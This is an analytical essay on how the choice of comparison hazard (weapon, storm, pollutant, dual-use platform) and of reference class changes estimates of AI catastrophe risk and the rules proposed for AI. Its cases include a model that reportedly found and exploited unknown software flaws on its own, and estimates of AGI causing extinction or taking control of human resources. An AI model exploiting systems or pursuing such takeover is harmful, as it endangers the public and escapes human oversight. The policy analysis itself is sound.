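# How the choice of comparison hazard shapes conclusions about regulating AI

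## What a comparison hazard is and what regulators take from it

People who argue about how to regulate artificial intelligence usually start by comparing it to a danger that governments already deal with. They may liken AI to nuclear weapons, industrial pollution, earthquakes and storms, or general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which have both harmless and harmful uses. This familiar danger is the argument's *comparison hazard*. The choice matters because people tend to borrow the rules used to manage that hazard.

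The same facts can lead to very different rules, as a case from 2026 shows. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown security flaws on its own in every major operating system and web browser. The worry is that attackers with a model like this will break into hospitals, banks and power companies faster than those organizations can fix their software.

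Within days, the title of Krishnan's *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026) compared the model to a weapon. Anyone who takes that title literally will want to keep the model out of the wrong hands by limiting who may use it, guarding the files that contain it, and perhaps restricting the chips a rival would need to build another. In the same week the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, and several partners released a briefing called "The AI Vulnerability Storm", with a risk register and eleven priority actions for companies. People can only prepare for a storm, which here means patching software and planning for break-ins. According to Joyce's *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses* (2026), the briefing closes with another comparison, the Y2K bug. Joyce also gives the dual-use description, in which the tools that help attackers help defenders too, and organisations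 that adopt them will find their own weaknesses first. On that view the sensible rule is to get the model to defenders quickly and punish misuse.

The comparison with pollution needs some explanation here. A developer who releases such a model earns the revenue, while thousands of organisations that never dealt with the developer each pay somewhat more for repairs and insurance. Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it. The usual remedies are to charge whoever causes the cost or to cap how much of it they may cause.

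These descriptions compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that by presenting the problem as one of keeping bad actors away from the model, Washington and the industry have put resources into restricting access and neglected to harden computer systems. *The Myths of Mythos*, from CEPA, another think tank, calls equating AI with nuclear weapons sloppy thinking and would prefer that governments disrupt and punish the attackers. The Stimson claim is hard to check, since officials who already favour access controls will also tend to compare AI to weapons, but it is plausible that the choice of comparison shifted some of the spending.

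### Reference classes and base rates

People mostly estimate how likely something is by counting past cases. For example, to estimate the chance that a driver will crash next year, an insurer looks at past crashes among similar drivers. That set of past cases is the *reference class*, and the share in which the outcome occurred is the *base rate*. If a class has *n* drivers and *k* of them crashed, the base rate is *k*/*n*. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the insurance example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

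The driver belongs to many classes. In an invented example, 4% of drivers in her city crash in a given year, compared with 2% of drivers who own her model of car and 9% of drivers under 25. All three figures can be correct, and collecting more data on any one class won't determine which applies to her. This is called the reference class problem. Looking only at under-25s in her city who own her model of car gives a closer match, but each added condition shrinks the sample. With enough conditions, the class contains only her, and her record of no crashes so far is too little data to estimate her risk.

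The choice of data is a minor problem for car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that estimates might vary by around 20% depending on the data used, which an insurer can tolerate. The problem gets worse as events get less ordinary. In an example they borrow from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have had no precedent, yet a forecaster could count it among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

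Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem. He argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability all run into variants of it. Roth and Tolbert (2025) show in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Decent estimates may therefore be possible for AI harms that recur by the thousand, such as attempted fraud, but these tools do not solve the problem for a single global catastrophe.

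Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They contrast it with asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones by modelling how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Nobody has a comparable curve for AI accidents. This argument seems right about extinction but weaker for AI regulation in general, since many of the harms regulators care about are frequent and countable. Freitas-Groff (2023) still tried to use reference classes for extinction in *AI Reference Classes*, and got priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

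### Probabilities and institutions

People look to a past hazard to learn how often it did harm, or to find laws and agencies they could copy. A comparison can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other. For example, some researchers have used animal extinctions as a reference class for human extinction. The resulting estimate may or may not be sound, but the comparison offers no agency for a legislature to copy.

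Nuclear weapons are roughly the opposite case. Their history offers many institutions to borrow but little evidence about frequencies, because it happened only once. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use this history to make recommendations about AI, and lists the "n=1 problem" among the limits that the reviewed authors acknowledge. These authors borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They also borrow *input control*, the restriction of a scarce ingredient, with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium. From domestic nuclear safety they take the principle that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

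Critics object that AI is software, that private companies develop it, and that it has uses throughout the economy, so lessons from nuclear weapons can't apply to it. Hatz answers that much of what scholars get from the comparison doesn't require a close resemblance. Nuclear strategy gives them a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Ambitious proposals are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once seriously discussed such a plan.

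This is a good defence of the comparison as a research tool. It is less useful to a legislator who wants to copy an agency, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires more similarity. How much more, and in what respect, depends on the agency. IAEA inspectors rely on a material that is scarce, physical and radioactive. Chips are physical too, but inspectors can't find them by their radiation, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it. A legislator therefore needs to know whether AI has the particular features that inspectors depend on, more than how closely it resembles uranium overall.

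*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) explicitly takes institutions from several hazards at once. It takes third-party audits, incident reporting and export controls from the nuclear comparison, and retraining programmes, wage insurance and competition policy from the Industrial Revolution. The history of computing mainly supplies the expectations that a few firms will dominate production, that use will spread widely and that privacy will suffer. Makrehchi regards all three comparisons as true together, and likens AI to nuclear technology only in its consequences, not in its physics.

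### Precaution, liability and monitoring

Whichever hazard people start from, they have to decide how much to do in advance, who pays afterwards, and what to monitor.

*Precaution* means acting before harm occurs and before anyone knows its probability well. Examples include licences, compulsory tests before release and bans. The case for it is that evidence about some hazards arrives too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but reply that a government which restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, especially when the burdens are large and fall unevenly, as they would if it stopped companies from releasing models openly. This objection applies most strongly to burdensome precautions, since a duty to report accidents needs far weaker evidence than a ban does.

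Liability comes in two main forms. Under *negligence*, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability* they pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The best-known statement of what reasonable care amounts to is that of the American judge Learned Hand, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the attendant had been away for twenty-one hours and nobody aboard noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for his absence. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions.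 The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damages from the sinking.

Under this formula, the choice of reference class can decide whether a developer is negligent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer could spend $2 million on extra security tests that would prevent a break-in costing other people $1 billion. If the probability of the break-in without the tests is 1 in 1,000, *P* × *L* is $1 million and the developer may skip them. If it is 1 in 100, *P* × *L* is $10 million and skipping them is negligent. Someone could easily arrive at the lower probability by counting the model among ordinary software releases, or at the higher one by counting it among new weapons. Hand faced the same choice, though he put no numbers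 into his formula. He observed that the danger varies with place and time, and judged the *Anna C* as a barge in a crowded wartime harbour on a short January day, where tugs were constantly moving the vessels around her. The risk would have looked smaller if he had considered barges in general.

Under strict liability a court can leave out this comparison. A developer who must pay *L* whenever the harm occurs has an expected loss of *P* × *L*, and so still has reason to spend *B* whenever *B* is smaller. In theory it takes as much care as it would under negligence, but the developer, rather than the judge, has to estimate *P*, and it also bears the losses that reasonable care would not have prevented. This assumes that the developer can pay. Harm on the scale that prompts comparisons with nuclear weapons would bankrupt most firms, and a firm has little financial reason to guard against losses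 beyond what it owns. Hatz reports that for such cases scholars look to nuclear liability law, which often channels claims to the operator, caps them, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

*Monitoring* is the collection of information on a hazard at its source, in its use, or in its effects. Nuclear inspectors monitor the source, seismologists mostly have to rely on effects, environmental agencies measure both the chimney and the air downwind, and an internet company watches what its users do. Where regulators monitor also limits which base rates can be calculated later, because the incidents they record today are the cases that somebody will count in ten years. If they inspect only data centres, nobody will be able to say how often AI-assisted fraud succeeds.

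### Maas's review of AI analogies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in a 2023 review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. They include "brain", "alien", "slave" and "the new electricity", and Maas notes what each one brings to policymakers' attention.

Maas argues that such comparisons affect policy at five stages. They influence innovation. The phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. They affect which academic fields study a technology's impacts, and with what methods. They help set the regulatory agenda, as when campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by stressing gruesome injuries, an approach that has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". When officials draft policy, the comparison narrows the options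 they consider. An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, and may overlook risks that arise during development. Finally, comparisons affect legislation and the courts, where lawyers routinely reason by analogy. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if judges see the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but probably won't if they see it as a creator of content.

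It is uncertain how much of this the comparisons cause. The evidence is mostly historical, and people often pick the comparison that suits what they already want. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and later gained a Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of the article, calls the term strategic rhetoric that helped to justify the military's role. The military may well have wanted that role before it adopted the metaphor. An experiment on metaphors for crime, which Maas also cites, found that their effect was too small to change which response most people preferred.

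Maas declines to rank the 55 metaphors because, he argues, a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is fair for metaphors in general, but it is too lenient when someone uses one to estimate a probability or design an agency, since the estimate can be badly wrong and the agency can fail.

The atlas covers the four comparisons from the Mythos case unevenly:

| Comparison | Nearest entries in the atlas | What policymakers attend to under that entry, according to Maas |
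|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | No entry; the closest is "source of unanticipated risks (algorithmic black swan)" | Diffuse harms and rare catastrophes that markets are unlikely to address; preparedness |
| Weapon | "Weapon"; "critical strategic asset (nuclear weapons)" | Proliferation, terrorism and the laws of war; races between states |
| Pollutant | "Societal pollutant (toxin)"; "environmental pollutant" | Damage to online information; energy use and supply chains |
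| Dual-use platform | "Generally enabling technology"; "technology base (foundation model)" | Spread across sectors and effects on inequality; unintended reuse and developer liability |

Some of these matches are loose. "Environmental pollutant" refers to literal pollution from building and running AI. The harmful side of dual use has its own entry, "malicious actor tool", separate from the enabling technologies.

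The missing entry for natural hazards is surprising, because the language is common. Nerlich (2024) describes writers who fear an AI tsunami in the labour market and others who hope to ride it. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, reports that media studies repeatedly find AI described as a natural force. It also finds surprisingly little academic work on pollution metaphors. Noonan, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, pictures people on a beach who see the wave coming, think they can't stop it, and wonder which way to run. That picture includes nobody to license, inspect or sue, although a company built Mythos and decided when to announce it. The SANS Institute briefing uses its storm metaphor more modestly, to get companies to prepare, and that advice doesn't depend on whether anyone is to blame for the threat.

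## How the reference class changes the estimated probability of catastrophe

Grouping AI with asteroids and supernovas gives a tiny probability of human extinction, while grouping it with species that came to dominate others gives a large one. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* takes several such classes and calculates from each the probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction by 2070. Superhuman AGI means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, as mentioned earlier.

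The exercise won a second prize in a 2023 contest that drew 135 submissions. The judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, but published its spreadsheet, so anyone can see which choices produce which numbers.

### Where the frequencies come from

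Five classes give a probability of extinction, and each needed a different kind of arithmetic.

For the class of known extinction threats, Freitas-Groff used published estimates for asteroids, supernovas, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and biological attacks. None of these has ever killed everyone, so the estimates come from physics or from extending the trend in smaller events. For bioterrorism, researchers fitted a power law, a curve on which attacks get steadily rarer as the death toll rises, and used it to estimate how often an attack would kill eight billion people. Their estimate of about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 1,800 over fifty years, is the highest in the class. Freitas-Groff left out estimates that rest on intuition, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for man-made risks, which partly explains why the estimates for this class are so low.

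The species class starts from what happened to other animals after humans arrived. About half of all megafauna species (the very large animals) died out, and 67% of megafauna genera. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions. With the same fossil evidence, dividing by eight turns 50% into 6.25%, and dividing by the 450 or so species of primate turns it into 0.11%. To convert thousands of years of human history into the first fifty years of AGI, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AGI would need as long as a biological species, and so would do almost nothing in that time, and half to the assumption that it would get through as much computation as all those human generations did.

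The product-defect class covers American cars, drugs and meat. About 58.5% of car models are recalled within fifty years, and 1.35% of new drugs leave the market over a safety problem. The estimated chance of dying from defective meat is about 2 in 10 billion. None of these outcomes is close to extinction. Freitas-Groff includes them because some people think any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic, but considers the class one of the least informative.

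For the class of existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents, fitting several curves to the recorded deaths and extending them to eight billion deaths. Normal and lognormal curves gave an annual probability of zero. Pareto curves, which allow for far more extreme events, gave between 2 and 10 in 100,000. No curve passed a test of fit, so the data don't establish which is right.

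Past inventions, which need a longer explanation, make up the remaining class. These are the averages for the first fifty years of AGI:

| Reference class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| AI systems so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0.52% |

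Reading these as probabilities "by 2070" assumes that AGI arrives soon, since the fifty years start when it does.

The classes cover the four comparison hazards unevenly. Natural hazards have the best base rate. Freitas-Groff derives a combined natural extinction risk of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 200,000 a year from how long humans and related species have survived. Even the upper figure is only 1 in 4,000 over fifty years. The estimate may be somewhat too low, because only a species that survived can look back at its record. A more serious problem with using it for AI is that a superhuman AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals and react to what people do.

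The weapons entries are biological attacks and nuclear war, and only biological attacks are frequent enough to count. The nuclear entry is 1 in 2 million a year and covers permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. It comes from a report that pooled other studies, and no count of past nuclear wars could confirm it. The only pollution entry is climate change, with the same figure. Ordinary pollution has no usable base rate for extinction, and extinction is probably the wrong outcome to count, because the usual harm from pollution is widespread and almost certain.

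Past inventions are the nearest match for a dual-use platform, but none has caused human extinction. Their record is more useful for estimating how often inventions transform society, which Freitas-Groff puts at between 1% and 18%, depending on which inventions count as candidates. The class with the highest average, newly dominant species, doesn't correspond to any of the four comparison hazards, so someone who argues only from those four will tend to get a lower probability than someone who considers that class.

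### The estimate from past inventions

Zero extinctions in *n* inventions doesn't mean that the probability is zero, any more than a new driver's clean record means that she can't crash. A common way to handle this is to start with a *prior*, a spread of belief about the unknown rate before seeing the data, and then update it. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, also called the Jeffreys prior. In the calculation it works as if someone had already seen half an extinction and half a harmless invention. Adding *n* harmless inventions gives an average estimate of

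0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + *n*) = 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

With 7 harmless inventions the answer is 0.5/8, or about 6%. With 81 it is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that one could imagine leading to something like extinction. Counting each invention separately gives about 81. Grouping them into distinct categories gives about 9, which leads to an estimate of 5%. Freitas-Groff also reached a count of roughly 7 by working out what share of today's emerging technologies attract plausible claims of extinction risk and applying that share to the past. The estimate therefore changes tenfold depending on what counts as a separate threatening invention, which can't be determined from the historical record.

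The prior matters even more. Beta(0.5, 0.5) has an average of 50%, which is a very high starting probability for extinction from a new invention. If the prior keeps the same weight as one observation but has an average of *m*, the estimate becomes *m*/(*n* + 1). The evidence divides the starting probability by *n* + 1 and does nothing else:

| Average of the prior | After 7 harmless inventions | After 81 harmless inventions |
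|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

Only the top row comes from Freitas-Groff. The other rows show the results from less alarming starting points. Freitas-Groff accepts the point and suggests treating the naive estimate as an upper bound, because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

An estimate can avoid a prior by asking which extinction rates the record makes implausible. If each invention had a probability *p* of causing extinction, the chance that *n* inventions would all turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 1% when *p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which is about 5.5% for 81 inventions and 48% for 7. With the shorter list, the record barely rules out a 50% chance of extinction per invention. Both calculations treat AGI as another draw from the same pool as earlier inventions, but people who worry about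 AGI usually think it is different.

### How to average classes that disagree

Someone who doesn't want to pick one class can average them, but the kind of average makes a large difference. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75% with a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.032% with a weighted geometric mean, a gap of more than a hundredfold. (For comparison, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 3% as of March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).)

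Two classes are enough to see why. The arithmetic mean of 0.0054% for known threats and 6.7% for new species is about 3.3%, half of the larger number, and it would hardly change if the smaller one were zero. A geometric mean multiplies the two and takes the square root, which gives about 0.2%. It depends on orders of magnitude, so one very low estimate pulls it down a long way, and a zero would pull it all the way to zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing each zero with the smallest positive value in the group. (He did so for the geometric means in the first table but not for the arithmetic ones, which is how the geometric mean for AI systems ended up higher.)

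The better average depends on what the classes represent. If exactly one class is the right model of AGI, and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. If each class gives a noisy estimate of the same underlying risk, with multiplicative errors, the geometric mean makes more sense. The arithmetic mean seems easier to defend for reference classes, because the disagreement is mostly about which past cases resemble AGI. But the result then depends heavily on the weight of the class with the highest estimated risk, and Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement, giving the most to species.

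The headline range is also a judgement, since single entries run from zero to 67%.

### From a probability to a rule

Suppose a rule would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, for instance from 1% to 0.9%. A government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, so extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000 without the rule, the expected loss is $800 billion and the rule is worth $80 billion. If the probability is 1 in 6, the expected loss is about $1,333 trillion and the rule is worth $133 trillion. Spread evenly over fifty years, the lower value is $1.6 billion a year, enough for a well-funded inspectorate. The higher value is $2.7 trillion a year, or roughly 2% of the world's current output.

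The same calculation gives a break-even probability. If a rule costs *C*, cuts the probability *p* by a fraction *r*, and the loss is *L*, it is worth adopting when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

This is Learned Hand's test for negligence, with the fraction *r* added because few precautions remove the whole risk. Here *r* × *L* is $800 trillion. A programme of tests and incident reports that costs $10 billion in total breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 80,000, so it passes anywhere in Freitas-Groff's range. A rule that costs $1 trillion, perhaps because it delays useful products, breaks even at 1 in 800, or 0.125%. It passes easily if the estimates are averaged arithmetically, which gives 3.75%, but fails if the same estimates are averaged geometrically, which gives 0.032%.

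Some precaution is worthwhile whichever reference class one uses. Even the smallest average in the first table, the geometric mean for known threats, would justify spending about $3 billion on such a rule. But the case for expensive precautions, such as a long pause in development, depends on the class.

Other assumptions also change the totals. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies $10 million per life. Using that value would multiply both ends of the range by ten and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even without counting future generations, though the answer depends on how well the spending works. Nobody has measured that for AI, so the tenth used above is an assumption.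 Because the cost side is also uncertain, *The Economics of p(doom)* asks instead how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

The estimate also depends heavily on which outcome people count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the expected loss from an event *E* as P(*E*) × E[*L* | *E*], the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. A broader event usually has a higher probability and a lower average loss. Freitas-Groff's reference classes, for instance, suggest that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of 16% to 26%. On the same evidence, such a transfer of control is far more likely than extinction, but the loss from it is much harder to estimate because the result could be anything from a prosperous automated economy to permanent subjugation.

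### Whether AI extinction has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject any attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a reference class. They argue that past extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They also argue that there is no reliable theory of technological progress and governance to reason from, so any estimate rests on personal judgement.

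Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether governments can trust forecasters because they have been right about other things. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports anything below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better.

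The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1% of the total if probabilities are spread evenly, and even there the expected difference in score is small. If ε is the lowest probability that G will report, the average difference under logarithmic scoring is on the order of ε². Chance variation hides a difference that small until there are about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which for ε = 0.01 is a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the figure is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, and no forecaster will ever have a record of either length. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to err upwards.

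This is a strong argument against trusting a particular small probability on the authority of whoever produced it. It is a weaker argument against a range derived from stated assumptions, because a reader can reject an assumption and see how the range changes.

Another reply is to count past catastrophes. Since 1500, about eleven wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or roughly two per century. Catastrophes that killed 10% were about ten times rarer, which suggests about a 10% chance of one in the next fifty years from all causes. Extending this pattern to an event that killed everyone gives a chance of about 1% in fifty years, nearly two hundred times the average for known threats in Freitas-Groff's table. Physics supports this kind of extrapolation for asteroids, but there is no good reason to expect it to hold here, because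 epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect and armies usually stop fighting long before everyone is dead. The historical rate is useful for planning against large disasters in general, but none of those disasters came from a new technology alone, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI would add to the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They also warn of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should override everything else. Anyone who puts an unlimited value on future generations can use any probability above zero to justify any rule. The calculation above avoids this by using a finite loss, though the totals are still enormous. Freitas-Groff adds that 1 in 10,000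 is much too high to count as a Pascalian probability.

A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it doesn't make the probability of catastrophe low. In practice, requiring a policy to be worthwhile even at negligible risk means evaluating it as if that probability were near zero. Measures that impose little burden and have other benefits, such as better computer security, would pass, but a burdensome safeguard that is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 1% would fail even if the true probability were 1%.

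### Reference class tennis

People can also choose a reference class because it gives the answer they want. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this long before the current debate on regulation. They disagreed over the *outside view*, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the case itself. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to support such a forecast, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, offered a reference class for the claim that AI has no close precedent, made up of all the occasions on which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it.

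*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis" and gives three rival classes for AI that improves itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said have never come true. Hanson grouped it with sudden accelerations in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own class would have been changes on the scale of the origin of life, where forecasts of business as usual fail badly. One of the three will look obviously right afterwards, but a regulator has to act beforehand, and would do nothing under the commenter's class but might accept almost any precaution under Yudkowsky's.

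Yudkowsky also complained that people use the outside view to end discussions. He accepted that it works well in ordinary cases. If students who plan to finish their homework ten days early keep finishing one day early, the sensible forecast is one day, and their reasons for expecting this time to be different deserve little attention. There are many past cases, and they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Neither is true of AI, so Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to pick a class, read off a number and refuse to hear about mechanisms. In the comments under the essay, Hanson denied having tried to stop anyone from arguing. He said that both kinds of forecast rely on abstractions, and that "intelligence" and "self-improvement" need a good track record just as "growth" does.

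Freitas-Groff accepts much of this and treats reference classes as a starting point. He replies to the tennis objection that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them all shows which ones a person must rely on to get a very high or very low estimate. In his list, only the fate of the megafauna gives an extinction probability well above one half. We can then ask someone who believes the risk is that high why AGI resembles humans arriving on a new continent more than it resembles everything else.

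The details of that case may be more useful than its frequency. Humans seem to have wiped out between 62% and 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the speed of arrival made the difference, the comparison supports releasing powerful systems gradually. This argument relies on a causal explanation rather than any particular probability, and Yudkowsky wanted the discussion to focus on causal explanations.

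The weighted averages are harder to defend. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, criticises forecasters who combine different views in a weighted sum with weights chosen by intuition. He points out that evidence from forecasting tournaments doesn't support this method, and that it owes its good reputation to careful work with reference classes. The 3.75% and 0.032% figures are open to the same criticism, even though Freitas-Groff publishes the weights and invites people to change them.

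### Harms that nobody has yet imagined

All of these methods start from something that has happened or that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves out much of the risk from advanced AI. It sorts catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history covers only past events and tends to assume that the worst past case is the worst possible one. The paper calls this assumption the Lucretius problem, a term from the essayist Nassim Taleb.

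The paper works out how much such an analyst would miss. Let λ be the yearly rate of a catastrophe that people could imagine but have not seen, ξ the average loss when it happens, and π the share of this risk that the analyst notices anyway. The error in the expected yearly loss is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

which is negative whenever π is below 1. In an invented example, a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $1 trillion has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of it underestimates the loss by $4 billion a year.

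As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed scenario and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the damage. The agency would then publish the results and repeat the process with a new scenario. American terrorism insurance already works partly this way. A government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, at a particular street corner in Atlanta and with a given wind direction. No such attack has happened. For AI, the scenario might be a terrorist who uses a model to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

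This would help most with catastrophes that are easy to describe once someone tries. It can't quantify the risk of catastrophes no one has imagined, and a regulator who has paid for many scenarios may wrongly conclude that the list is complete. It could also produce estimates that are too high. The paper considers frightened underwriters who inflate the probability of an event so terrible that it would lead a regulator to ban or delay the technology. But its basic model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which can't be checked for an event that has never occurred. The paper recommends that the people who write the scenarios work independently of those who price them. That should reduce the problem, but underwriters follow the same news as everyone else, and if they all share the same fear, more rounds will make the estimate look more precise without making it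 more accurate.

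## AI compared to a natural hazard

Nobody can stop an earthquake, so governments save lives by changing how people build, where they live and how fast rescuers arrive. Someone who thinks of AI as a natural hazard will likewise prepare for the damage from powerful systems, on the assumption that such systems will keep arriving.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners divide risk into parts. The *hazard* is the event that may do harm, such as an earthquake. *Exposure* means the people and property in its path, and *vulnerability* covers whatever makes them easy to hurt, such as weak masonry or poor health. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the UN's disaster agency, treats risk as a function of all three. The simplest version multiplies them:

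risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Suppose a city of 1 million people has a 2% chance each year of a severe earthquake, which would kill 0.5% of them. The expected number of deaths is

0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 100 a year.

In most years nobody dies, but each year there is a 2% chance of an earthquake that kills 5,000 people, so expected deaths are 100 a year. Planners can't change the chance of an earthquake. If stronger buildings halve the share of people killed, expected deaths fall to 50 a year. If a fifth of the population moves to safer ground instead, they fall to 80, and both measures together bring them down to 40. Because expected deaths depend on the number of people exposed multiplied by the share of them killed, moving people saves an average of 20 lives a year on its own but only 10 once the buildings are stronger.

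The formula can also be applied to hazards that are not natural. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an online guide, includes human activities in its definition of a hazard. For AI, the hazard term could be the yearly chance that someone uses a new model for a major attack on computer systems. Exposure would be the number of people who depend on those systems, and vulnerability would be the share of them who would be harmed in an attack. The natural-hazard comparison is distinctive because people who use it treat the hazard term as a constant and work on the other two.

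### Precaution, liability and monitoring with a fixed hazard

If the hazard is fixed, licences and bans can't reduce it. Precaution then has to mean preparedness, such as stockpiles and rehearsed plans, and *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. In Learned Hand's formula, precautions with burden *B* would reduce the loss *L* but not the probability *P*.

Liability is a weak remedy for natural hazards because there is often nobody to sue. Even when someone's property did the damage, common-law courts may excuse them under the *act of God* defence if the cause was a natural event that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. In the English case *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), an extraordinary rainstorm burst the dams of a landowner's ornamental lakes, and the water swept away four bridges. The landowner would normally have been strictly liable for the escaping water,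 but the court accepted the defence. When nobody is liable, victims bear the losses unless insurers or the state cover them.

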